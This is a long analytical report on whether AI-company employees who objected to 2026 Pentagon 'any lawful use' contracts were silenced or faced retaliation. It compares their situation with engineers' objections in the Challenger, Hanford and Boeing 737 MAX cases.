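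She was describing other people's feelings, and she had just resigned in protest and wanted to change the company. But she had spent a year trying to recruit colleagues, and had presumably heard many of them explain why they wouldn't join. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* says that other current and former employees told the BBC they feared speaking publicly about military work could damage their careers.

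Google's reply doesn't contradict any of this, because employees can expect retaliation even when their company forbids it. The reply also concerns internal channels, while much of the fear was about speaking in public. If an employee uses an internal channel to report misconduct, such as a colleague taking a bribe, someone will investigate. It isn't clear what there is to investigate when she objects to a lawful contract that the company's leaders have already approved.

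In September, Kirsch made a protected disclosure about a related matter, a clause in a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. British law shields people who make such disclosures from reprisal. He says the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and that nothing changed after he raised it, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. On 21 October, Liguori told the BBC that in principle she could never criticise Google for the rest of her life, and Kirsch published the clause's wording the same day. On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November, a spokesperson said Google had recently removed the restriction on former employees from contracts for new hires.

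That left existing staff with a promise instead of an amended contract. By 1 December, the company was reportedly preparing to amend those contracts too (Steinhorn, 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*). Google didn't say when it had changed the terms for new hires, so the change may have begun before the interviews. But to employees, it would have looked as if publicity had brought change within nine days, after a formal disclosure had failed to do so for weeks.

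One employee told the Washington Post that an unenforceable clause could only be there to "basically intimidate people". The clause dates from at least 2024, before the Pentagon made its demand. Some staff found it in their own contracts only after hearing Liguori's interview, so it can't have deterred them before then. Once staff knew about it, it may have deterred some from leaving and speaking out, at least until Google said it wouldn't enforce it. Dozens joined an internal discussion, where some openly criticised the clause and others posted an emoji referring to George Orwell's *1984*.

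The two employees who spoke to the Post stayed anonymous because they feared consequences from the company, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). The two union supporters who spoke to Steinhorn were also anonymous, but that may have been partly a tactic, since they took inspiration from a Serbian student movement that avoided having recognisable leaders.

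A claim of actual retaliation has come from the same London offices, but it doesn't concern the Pentagon agreements. Booth (2026), in *AI engineer says Google unfairly sacked him after he protested*, reported on 20 May that an AI engineer alleges Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its work for the Israeli government. He had handed out flyers at DeepMind saying that Google provided "military AI to forces committing genocide". Google told Computer Weekly that it respects the right to join a union and doesn't treat members differently. The claim is unproven, but it became public less than a month after the Pentagon deal. Colleagues deciding whether to object to that deal are unlikely to have been reassured that his protest concerned a different military.

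### OpenAI changed its contract

OpenAI announced its classified deal on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, so the timing angered people inside and outside the company. Nolan reports that employees dissented, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Caitlin Kalinowski was among those who left over the deal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement, and the company amended it.

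The amendment seems to have added some protection. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, appeared to guarantee that the government wouldn't use the company's models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. He cautioned that less of OpenAI's contract was available than of Google's, so other clauses might undo the protection. OpenAI had still accepted "all lawful use", but its staff got a better version of the deal after objecting, which Google's staff did not.

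It is hard to say how much credit the employees deserve, because OpenAI's customers objected at the same time. Cancelled subscriptions cost the company money immediately, whereas employees who complain usually keep working. Google's deal attracted less attention. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Nolan he was disappointed by how little internal and public debate it had caused. Nolan's DeepMind source suspected that Google was counting on people having lost interest after the uproar over OpenAI.

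The order in which companies signed may have made a difference to the people who objected. OpenAI's staff could say that their company had broken ranks with Anthropic. By the time Google signed two months later, "any lawful use" was becoming the industry standard. A Google manager could ask an objector why Google should turn down terms that its main competitors had accepted.

### What dissent meant at Anthropic

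At Anthropic, an employee who opposed unrestricted military use would have agreed with the chief executive. An employee who objected to the company's decision would have had to argue that it should accept the Pentagon's terms, or that its existing military policy, which allowed offensive cyber operations, was already too permissive.

Public dissent in either direction is hard to find. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February and published his farewell letter. The American Bazaar quotes him as saying he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Gizmodo found the letter vague about what worried him, and nothing in its account connects him to the Pentagon dispute, so attributing his resignation to military pressure would be a guess.

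A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff were quiet because they are "Dario-pilled", or devoted to Dario Amodei and his mission. The employee added that some were nonetheless becoming interested in organising, mainly because they worried about power becoming too concentrated in the company. This is an outsider's opinion of a competitor, so it deserves little weight. Staff may instead be quiet because they joined Anthropic for its promise to be careful and approve when it keeps that promise.

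They may also have had reasons to hide any disagreement. Government lawyers had used a message from Amodei to his employees as evidence against the company. An engineer who thought soldiers should have Claude on the Pentagon's terms could reasonably have worried that the lawyers would use her messages too. If she kept quiet because she feared her colleagues' reaction, that would also be a chilling effect, though it would favour the people who wanted limits.

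### Objecting across company lines

Employees of Google and OpenAI worked together on two of the protests. Their joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", opposed using AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nearly 1,000 people had signed it by March, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*.

The title refers to a problem that a petition inside one company can't solve. Suppose Google and OpenAI would each refuse the Pentagon's terms if it were sure the other would too. If neither is sure, each has a reason to sign first. A joint letter lets managers at both companies see that their competitor's staff also object. But it can't bind either company, and both later accepted the Pentagon's terms.

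On 9 March, 37 Google and OpenAI employees signed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit. Writing as individuals, they told the court that Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons were legitimate. They also argued that the supply-chain-risk designation discouraged professional debate about the benefits and dangers of AI. Dean was the most senior signatory from Google. Turner had encouraged him to sign.

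The brief is odd evidence for a chilling effect, because the 37 people who complained of one in it were willing to contradict the government under their own names, though they spoke partly for colleagues who weren't. By Turner's count, 18 of the signatories worked at DeepMind, whereas about 250 people had signed the private petition to Dean less than two weeks earlier. Turner says the number was low because the organisers put the brief together in a hurry, and he recruited eight of the 18 himself. Most of the 250 may never have been asked to sign the brief, so the gap is not clear evidence that they were afraid to go public.

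### Why the Pentagon noticed

The protests worried some Pentagon officials as well as the companies. The New York Times reported on 18 March that these officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after employees protested. A former official said the Google signatures on the court brief had added to the concern. Some in the administration feared Google might agree to broad military use and then back out again.

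An official who wants to be sure that a model will still be available in three years has a sensible reason to ask about staff objections. Suppose she is choosing between two equally good models, and the chief scientist at one of the companies has just sided with a supplier she is fighting in court. She may prefer the other company's model without wanting to silence anyone. But a sales executive at the scientist's company would learn that an employee's signature can lose him a contract, and he would have a reason to want quieter staff even if the Pentagon never mentioned them.

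This was a more direct threat to objectors than the punishment of Anthropic. Anthropic lost its military business because its leadership refused a term, whereas Google employees could put a sale at risk just by making officials doubt that the company's leadership would keep its word. In terms of the earlier inequality, *p × B > q × C*, the buyer's wariness could raise both the chance that objecting works (*p*) and the chance that it provokes reprisal (*q*). A DeepMind researcher described the first effect in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), saying that employees' leverage had never been very direct and had always depended on making controversial projects too costly to continue.

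The officials' doubts delayed the deal by a few weeks at most. Google signed about 40 days after the Times report. It could reassure the Pentagon without quieting its employees because the contract reportedly gives Google no veto over lawful uses and commits it to adjusting its safety filters at the government's request. Those terms make employee protests less of a threat to the Pentagon, but employees could still push Google not to renew the contract, which is how its work on Project Maven ended.

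There is little evidence that Google acted on its incentive to silence people. Dean stayed for five months after signing the brief, and Turner says Pichai tried to keep him. A less famous signatory might have been treated differently, and would probably be less willing to tell a reporter about it.

### Fewer names than in 2018

The Week's *Project Maven* reports that the 2018 petition drew more than 4,000 signatures. The 2026 letter to Pichai had over 600 when Google signed the Pentagon deal and later reached about 1,000, by one researcher's estimate. The main protest of 2026 therefore drew at most a quarter as many signatures, even though Google had grown considerably since 2018.

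| Date | What employees signed | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google petition against Project Maven | Over 4,000 |
| 2024 | DeepMind letter against military contracts | Nearly 200 |
| February 2026 | Private petition to Jeff Dean | About 250 |
| February 2026 | Google and OpenAI staff's joint letter | Nearly 1,000 by March |
| March 2026 | Court brief supporting Anthropic | 37 |
| April 2026 | Letter to Pichai | Over 600, later about 1,000 |
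| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier", from staff at several companies | Over 1,100 |

In the eight years after Maven, Google closed mailing lists, fired the Nimbus protesters and deleted its promise not to build weapons. Some opponents of military work had left, and some of the remaining staff didn't know about the letter. Any of these could have reduced the number of signatures without any threat from the Pentagon.

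A comparison within DeepMind, over a shorter period, suggests the opposite. In 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, according to TIME. In February 2026, as Anthropic's deadline approached, about 250 people, mostly from DeepMind, signed the petition to Dean in a day or two. The numbers aren't strictly comparable. The petition was easier to sign because it was private and asked one sympathetic executive for help, and DeepMind may also have had more staff by then. But if the Pentagon's threat had frightened DeepMind staff into silence, fewer people should have signed in 2026 than in 2024.

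Tech workers' fear of retaliation also predates the threat. Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* reports that in October 2021 more than 90 Google and 300 Amazon workers condemned Project Nimbus in an open letter, which they all signed anonymously "because we fear retaliation". In 2026, by contrast, directors and vice-presidents signed the letter to Pichai by name. Senior people are safer than junior ones, but they have more to lose if the company stops trusting them.

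"Pacing the Frontier" drew the longest list of signatures in 2026. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it in July to ask for a collective slowdown in AI development, and Clubic puts the figure at over 1,200. It shows that AI employees will sign a public letter about danger when they think the cause is worth it. But it didn't ask any company to give up a customer that its competitors would then take. It also had sympathisers among company leaders, and in September Hassabis supported Amodei's call to slow AI development. An employee risks much less by asking for something her bosses might want than by asking them to turn down the Pentagon.

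### Were they silenced?

The employees whose actions are on record signed letters, wrote to executives and criticised their employers in the press. At Google, Pichai signed the deal despite a letter from more than 600 of his staff, while employees at OpenAI won a partial improvement. Describing these employees as silenced would be inaccurate, and it would understate the companies' responsibility by implying that executives never heard the objections.

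There is much less evidence about everyone else. If 100 people in an office of 1,000 sign a letter, the other 900 might all support the contract. Or 300 might support it, 300 might not know about it, 200 might think the letter pointless and 100 might be afraid. The letter would be the same in either case. The reports of fear from Liguori, the BBC's other sources and the Post's two employees make it very likely that some Google DeepMind staff are in the last group, but nobody has shown how many.

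No one has shown that the government's pressure created the fear, either. Employees objected more as the Pentagon acted against Anthropic. They launched the joint letter while the Pentagon was still threatening the company, and filed the court brief less than two weeks later, after the designation. Simple deterrence would have reduced objections, though employees also had more to object to. Comparing companies doesn't settle the question, because nearly all the leading American ones had signed agreements by May, and Anthropic's staff were on the same side as their management.

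Turner also sought support outside Google. He asked Stuart Russell, a prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, to have his International Association for Safe and Ethical AI speak up for Anthropic. Russell agreed on stage at its conference, but the promised member poll and the statement never appeared. Turner received several explanations, including lack of time. He suspects that fear of the Trump administration was part of the reason, both there and among senior people at Google. His suspicion is weak evidence of other people's motives, but if he's right, contracts don't explain all of the silence, because some of it came from people with no AI contract to protect.

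The evidence supports futility better than fear as an explanation for what happened at Google. Turner got a polite referral and then no answer, Kirsch said his disclosure changed nothing, and Liguori concluded that petitions didn't work. Colleagues who saw this didn't need to be threatened to decide that objecting was a waste of time.

Staff had at least one reason to think objections could still stop a project, because Google reportedly withdrew from bidding for a drone contract after an internal ethics review. Turner gives the company credit for this but points out that it helps little with the Pentagon deal. Reviewers can recognise a drone contract as military hardware and weigh the harm, but they don't know what uses they are assessing when a contract allows any lawful use on a classified network.

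By autumn, some staff who still thought it worth objecting had turned to the union. Members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind had voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition in the spring, though staff outside the union had no vote. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. One union official complained that management had treated the earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

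Steinhorn's sources expected about 1,200 London employees to be eligible to vote. A secret ballot would let them express a view without their managers learning it, which no petition can do. But they would be voting on whether to have a union. Some who want the right to refuse military work may dislike unions, and some who want a union may care mostly about their pay.

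## What happened in other industries when engineers objected under contract pressure?

Most of what is known about the 2026 disputes comes from interviews, leaked documents and one company's lawsuits. In some older cases, official investigators questioned the engineers who objected and the managers who overruled them, and read the contracts. Three American cases stand out: the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, a nuclear waste plant at Hanford in Washington state, and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner.

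### Challenger

Morton Thiokol made the solid rocket motors used to launch the space shuttle. NASA was the only buyer, and Thiokol had been the only supplier since 1973, according to *NASA's Procurement of Solid Rocket Booster Motors* (1986), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Analysts put Thiokol's revenue from NASA at $300 million to $400 million a year, which the company didn't dispute.

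The contract rewarded Thiokol mainly for saving money. According to GAO's *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988), Thiokol could keep 60% of any savings below the target cost, up to a limit, and it earned a bonus when a batch of motors flew successfully. By the time of the accident, it had earned $6.9 million for low costs and $2.4 million for successful flights. NASA could cut Thiokol's fee by $10 million if a fault in the motors destroyed a shuttle or killed the crew, but only if NASA could show that the design had not met the specifications.

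These terms did not penalise Thiokol for a near miss. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each motor to keep hot gas in. By January 1986 gas had leaked past the seals more than 25 times, yet Thiokol was eligible for a near-maximum incentive fee of about $75 million, according to a congressional study reported by the Los Angeles Times (1986).

Thiokol was also negotiating to sell NASA another 120 to 180 motors. At an estimated $8 million to $9 million per booster, the order would have been worth roughly $1 billion to $1.6 billion, around a hundred times the penalty for losing a shuttle. On 21 January, a week before the launch, NASA told four rival firms the terms on which one of them could become a second supplier. (The Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast* dates NASA's announcement to late December.) A NASA official told the newspaper that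 Thiokol was "not pleased", and that the prospect of competition had helped to lower its asking price.

On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah heard that the temperature in Florida would be about 26°F (-3°C) at launch the next morning. The coldest O-ring on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and the seals on that flight had leaked badly. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to close the gap in time. That evening the engineers made their case to NASA on a conference call, and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

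The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, took testimony from nearly everyone on the call. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the contract, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and by his own account may have asked whether it wanted NASA to wait until April. But Hardy also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol therefore had nearly a veto over the launch, a power the Pentagon refuses to give AI companies.

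Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot that had blown past the seals on the earlier cold flight. Each stopped when he saw that he wasn't persuading them. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended the launch.

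Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night it was trying to prove that the motor would fail, and it couldn't. No one could have proved it. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that five of the six joints held even on the day of the accident, so an engineer who had "proved" that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong.

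When Thiokol came back on the line, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one spoke. Someone who joined the call then would have thought Thiokol was unanimous. Boisjoly still disagreed, but he had already objected and thought there was no point in trying again. He also told the Commission that managers have a right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. So his silence came more from a sense of futility, and perhaps deference, than from fear.

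Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing with the NASA managers there. He warned them that if something went wrong, he wouldn't want to be the one explaining the decision to a board of inquiry. They told him it wasn't his concern and that they would pass on his worries as advice. Almost immediately afterwards, Mulloy called the shuttle programme's manager about the weather facing the booster recovery ships, but he didn't mention the O-rings because he considered that problem settled at his own level. Four senior officials, including the launch director, told the Commission that they had never heard of Thiokol's objections. The Commission also found that no one had thought to invite NASA's own safety staff to the call with Thiokol.

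Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against the views of their engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer".

Boisjoly and McDonald's trouble at Thiokol started after they told the Commission about their objections to the launch; the company hadn't punished them for objecting at the time. In May 1986 both complained that Thiokol had stripped them of their normal responsibilities, which angered the Commission's chairman, William Rogers, and several members of Congress. Under that pressure Thiokol restored McDonald's standing and put him in charge of redesigning the joint. Colleagues and neighbours shunned Boisjoly in a part of Utah where many families depended on Thiokol. He went on sick leave, never returned to his job, and later made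 a living lecturing on engineering ethics. Both men had given the Commission much the same account, so testifying didn't by itself determine what happened to either.

Thiokol, the only company that could make the motors for NASA, did better than Boisjoly. It gave up $10 million of its fee, and in return NASA agreed not to conclude formally that the company was responsible. Thiokol also did about $505 million of redesign and recovery work without earning a fee. But the contract's estimated cost more than doubled, and the most Thiokol could earn in fees rose from $84.4 million to $86 million, even after the reduction.

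### Was the danger already normal?

The Commission's finding makes it sound as though Thiokol traded safety for a contract. The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first thought something similar. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she says the Commission's report had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers". Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes the theory behind this expectation, in which managers break a rule when they expect the gain to outweigh the likely penalty. A worried researcher makes a similar calculation before deciding whether to object.

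After years of archival research, Vaughan came to think that this theory was wrong about Challenger. In her 1996 book on the launch decision, she argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually learned to accept damage to the O-rings, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". The designers had not expected hot gas to reach the seals. When it did, engineers studied the damage, concluded that the seal still had a safety margin, and recommended flying again. The shuttle came back safely, so the next damaged ring seemed familiar. On this account, the managers on the call believed the joint was safe enough and weren't knowingly risking seven lives. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) summarises two causes she found besides schedule pressure. Separate parts of the organisation didn't share what they knew, and people explained away unwelcome test results.

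The Commission's own evidence supports much of this. Six times in a row, Mulloy had waived a formal restriction on launching with the seal problem. His project had stopped classing O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the usual reports about it never went up the chain of command. According to a June 1986 Los Angeles Times report, the Commission wrote that managers had come to see the problem as "an acceptable flight risk". Boisjoly, the most determined objector, testified that he had been comfortable flying with the joint under normal conditions. He was alarmed by flying it so far outside past experience.

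The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), a second official inquiry, also put less weight on the night of the call. It blamed years of poor technical decisions rather than poor communication. Managers at every level had seen information about the joint, and nobody had suggested grounding the shuttles. But the committee didn't dismiss contracts as a cause. It found that NASA's incentives emphasised cost and schedule over safety, and that the goal of 24 flights a year had contributed directly to unsafe launches. It admitted that Congress had helped create that pressure.

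Vaughan and the Commission disagree about motive more than about events. Her account explains why experienced people could listen to the engineers and still believe the launch was safe. It explains less well why a recommendation against launching became a recommendation for it within thirty minutes. The O-rings were as familiar a risk at nine o'clock as at eleven. Mason said the managers had discussed a technical reason to launch, tests in which a badly cut O-ring still sealed, but by Boisjoly's account no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. The main change was the customer's displeasure, and Lund said he had never had such a reaction from Marshall before.

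That is evidence of pressure from a customer, but not from the contract under negotiation. No testimony has emerged that anyone mentioned the new order during the private discussion. Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, and Hardy remembered the call as much like many others. Thiokol's spokesman argued that a rival would need at least five years to start taking its business, and that the company would have the contract for as long as the shuttle flew. His argument is quite persuasive, and Thiokol was unlikely to lose the order over one delayed launch.

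GAO noted that Thiokol's lawyers might have argued the opposite if NASA had sued: that NASA had used "economic duress" to get the recommendation while the next contract was under discussion. The two sides settled, so no court tested the claim. Thiokol had obvious reasons to deny the pressure in public and to allege it in court, so neither position would be strong evidence of what its managers thought that night.

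The contract probably did its harm before the engineers objected. For years Thiokol had earned more by saving money than by fixing a joint that always seemed to hold, and GAO warned in 1986 that a sole supplier may have little incentive to correct safety problems. The payment terms and both companies' habits had made the problem routine by the time the engineers asked their managers to treat it as urgent.

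### Hanford

The US government made plutonium for nuclear weapons at Hanford and left tens of millions of gallons of radioactive waste in ageing underground tanks. The Department of Energy hired Bechtel to build a plant that would turn this waste into glass. Bechtel's main subcontractor, URS, employed Walter Tamosaitis as an engineering manager on the project. Nobody else was buying such a plant, so the department was the sole customer, as NASA had been.

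The contract paid Bechtel for reaching milestones by set dates. One milestone, due at the end of June 2010, required Bechtel to resolve doubts about whether the plant's tanks would mix the waste properly. In a badly mixed tank, heavy particles containing plutonium could settle at the bottom, or flammable hydrogen could build up. EHS Today's *Safety Board Says Hanford Site Has 'Atmosphere Adverse' to Safety* (2011) reports that Tamosaitis thought important issues were still unresolved and questioned whether Bechtel had met the milestone, which carried a multi-million-dollar bonus.

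Within days of the deadline, URS had taken Tamosaitis off the project. His lawyer said the company moved him to a basement cubicle where he did "no meaningful work". On 16 July he wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal agency that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. He alleged that he had lost his post because he raised technical problems that could affect safety. The companies denied retaliating against him.

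The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can't order the Energy Department to do anything, but it can investigate, and the department must respond publicly to its recommendations. Boisjoly had no comparable body to turn to on the night before the launch. The Board spent most of a year reading documents and interviewing people at the plant. In June 2011 its members unanimously approved Recommendation 2011-1, *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant*. The first finding is headed "A Chilled Atmosphere Adverse to Safety Exists". The Board judged that the project's flawed safety culture had "a substantial probability of jeopardizing" the entire tank cleanup.

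Of the three cases, this one comes closest to an official finding of a chilling effect. The Board looked beyond Tamosaitis to how other people on the project behaved, and concluded that managers discouraged staff from raising technical safety concerns. It blamed managers at both the contractors and their customer, the Energy Department.

The department responded slowly. It accepted the recommendation on 30 June 2011 but disputed some of the findings behind it, and in August the Board asked it to clarify what it had accepted. The department replied in September and sent its plan for carrying out the recommendation on 27 December, according to its covering letter (Department of Energy, 2011). The Board didn't close the matter until July 2019, when it concluded that the department had adequately addressed the underlying causes, as ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Closes Hanford Waste Treatment Plant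 Safety Recommendation* (2019) reported.

Tamosaitis won the argument but did not get his job back. URS laid him off in 2013. A federal appeals court revived his lawsuit against the company after a lower court had thrown it out, and in August 2015 URS settled for $4.1 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement came five years after he left the project, and most engineers considering an objection could not count on being able to wait that long or being paid that much. Such disputes continued after the Board's recommendation. In February 2014 URS fired Donna Busche, a safety manager on the same project who had also raised concerns. She called the firing retaliation, and URS said it was because of her conduct.

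The timing in Tamosaitis's case is more suggestive than in Lund's. A bonus depended on closing an issue by a certain day, he said it shouldn't be closed, and he was taken off the project almost at once. The companies' defenders could say that he was due for reassignment anyway, or that he was hard to work with. The Board's wider finding doesn't prove his own claim, and the case settled before a jury could decide it. But even without a verdict, an engineer who saw him removed could have concluded that it was risky to object before the next milestone.

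### Boeing

Boeing sold the 737 MAX to many airlines, none of which could have dictated its design, but one early contract gave the company a strong reason to avoid one safety measure, simulator training for pilots. In December 2011, Boeing signed a deal with Southwest Airlines, the plane's first American customer. According to a passage from a House committee report quoted by AirInsight, Boeing would have to cut the price of each plane by at least $1 million if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required pilots of the previous 737 to train for the new one in a simulator. Southwest initially ordered 150 planes, so at least $150 million was at stake.

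The clause made commercial sense. Simulator time is expensive and keeps pilots off the schedule, so an airline would pay less for a plane that required it. Boeing was also competing with a new Airbus model, and other airlines wanted to avoid the training too. But the clause meant that Boeing could lose money if its engineers discovered something that led the FAA to ask for more training.

The most important such discovery concerned MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot, based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development. Within hours of getting approval for the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove all references to the software from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing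 346 people.

An engineer like Boisjoly is harder to find in the 737 MAX case. A Boeing engineer did ask in a 2015 email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design. The best-known internal warning came from Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, who wrote to the head of the programme in June 2018 and urged him to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing kept the line running, and Pierson retired that summer. Investigators didn't trace either crash to the problems he described, so his case shows how Boeing treated a warning, but not whether heeding it would have prevented the accidents.

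Some of Boeing's own employees were also responsible for raising objections, because the FAA lets some of a manufacturer's engineers check designs on its behalf while the manufacturer pays them. Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016. About four in ten of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and about three in ten worried about the consequences of reporting it. Such a survey is rarer than a dramatic resignation and more useful as evidence, because it includes people who never went public. However, it doesn't show how much of the pressure came from the Southwest clause, and employees who felt pressure may have been more willing to reply.

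In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus, which led Boeing to cut costs and avoid slowing production, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The committee also blamed Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions about MCAS, its managers for a lack of transparency, and the FAA for weak oversight. The majority party's staff wrote the report, but Republicans were also critical. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, found that the FAA retaliated against whistleblowers and that Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests during the plane's recertification.

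The House committee found that FAA officials had sided with Boeing after their own inspectors recommended otherwise. An engineer who lost an argument at Boeing therefore could not necessarily escape the pressure by going to the regulator, because specialists there could lose the same argument to their own managers.

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training pilots would need. The Southwest discount depended on that decision. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of breaking the agreement, but they agreed to drop the case under a new one, and a judge dismissed it in November 2025.

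Congress had also required the FAA to appoint a panel of outside experts to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024, weeks after part of the fuselage blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight. It found that senior managers thought better of the company's safety culture than other employees did, and that, more than seven years after Boeing's own survey, some staff still hesitated to report problems for fear of retaliation. Boeing had reorganised its engineers who work on the FAA's behalf so that programme managers had less power over them. The panel thought this had reduced the interference, but found that managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs.

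### What carries over to AI companies

The pressure took a different form in each contract, and the Pentagon's demands on AI companies differ again.

| Case | Buyers | What the money depended on | What the objectors doubted | Where they could take it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | NASA alone | Low costs and successful flights, with a much larger order pending | Whether a seal would work in the cold | Their managers, then NASA's, who did not pass it on |
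| Hanford | The Energy Department alone | Finishing a task by a set date | Whether tanks would mix waste safely | An independent federal board |
| 737 MAX | Many airlines | Avoiding simulator training | Whether software and production were safe | Their managers, and the FAA |
| Military AI in 2026 | The Pentagon, alongside many commercial customers | Accepting "any lawful use" | Whether a model is reliable enough, or whether a use is right | Company executives, with little access to classified uses |

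A company can face contract pressure even when it has many customers. Boeing had dozens, but a clause in its contract with Southwest gave it a reason to withhold information about its software from pilots. Anthropic didn't depend on military sales, but the government threatened the rest of its business, which neither NASA nor Southwest seems to have done to its supplier.

Fixed dates gave Hanford's managers an immediate reason to want arguments to end. A researcher who objected on the morning of Anthropic's deadline would likewise have been asking executives for time they did not have. Hegseth's memo makes speed a continuing condition of military business, because he wants new models within 30 days of release. If testing has found a problem by day 25, a safety team may be in Lund's position, having to prove that the model will fail instead of asking the company to prove that it works.

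Classified work would make such proof even harder. Boisjoly had photographs, measurements and the rings from earlier flights, but they did not satisfy the customer. An AI researcher who can't see how the military uses her model would have far less evidence.

The comparison works best for objections like Amodei's to autonomous weapons, which rested on a prediction about how the model would perform, much like Boisjoly's prediction about rubber. Engineers can test that prediction, and a battlefield accident could confirm it. Amodei's objection to mass surveillance has no equivalent in the three cases, because it would still apply if the model worked exactly as the customer wanted.

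This difference affects how much protection an objector can expect. After Challenger, nobody could seriously call McDonald a nuisance, and politicians were willing to defend him. A federal board accepted Tamosaitis's complaint as grounds to look into the project. A researcher who opposes lawful surveillance may never be vindicated in this way. If the system works, her managers will see that the customer is happy, and the contract's supporters may think that events have proved her wrong.

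Engineers can also object on technical grounds. Thiokol's engineers could point to a temperature and recommend waiting until the weather warmed up, and managers could disagree with them without having to discuss whether NASA ought to fly shuttles at all. A researcher with a moral objection can try to present it as a technical one, for instance by writing about error rates when she is really worried about surveillance. But if the next version of the model fixes the errors, her own argument will support approving it.

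All three cases are subject to a serious bias, because investigators usually study disasters. Suppose managers overrule their engineers before 100 launches, and three of the launches fail. Investigators will study those three and find a worried engineer each time. They won't hold hearings about the other 97 launches, where the engineers' fears did not come true and some of the engineers may have been wrong. Always heeding the objector would have prevented the three failures but also cancelled 97 launches that would have succeeded, and a study of the failures alone would miss that loss. The same bias affects estimates of how companies treat objectors, which are better made from surveys that include people whose cases never became public.

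Hanford is a partial exception. The Board investigated before the plant had opened or any tank had failed, because an engineer wrote to it and it had the authority to ask questions. Its finding about a chilled atmosphere therefore didn't depend on hindsight. Without the investigation, the public might have learned more about the tanks from a later accident, but much less about who had been afraid to speak.

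Failures in military AI may not get the attention disasters usually attract. Millions of people saw Challenger break apart. But if a model on a classified network wrongly puts a man on a watch list, he may never learn why officers keep stopping him at airports, and nobody outside the network will think to ask whether an engineer objected.

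## How often do employees report wrongdoing, and what happens to them?

Accident investigators mostly meet objectors whose fears came true, while surveys can also reach employees who reported minor misconduct and suffered no retaliation. One of the largest surveys is the Global Business Ethics Survey, which the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, has run in some form since 1994 and now conducts in 42 countries. In the 2023 edition, 46% of the employees worldwide who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, the same share as in 2020, according to Jaclyn Jaeger, who writes about corporate compliance.

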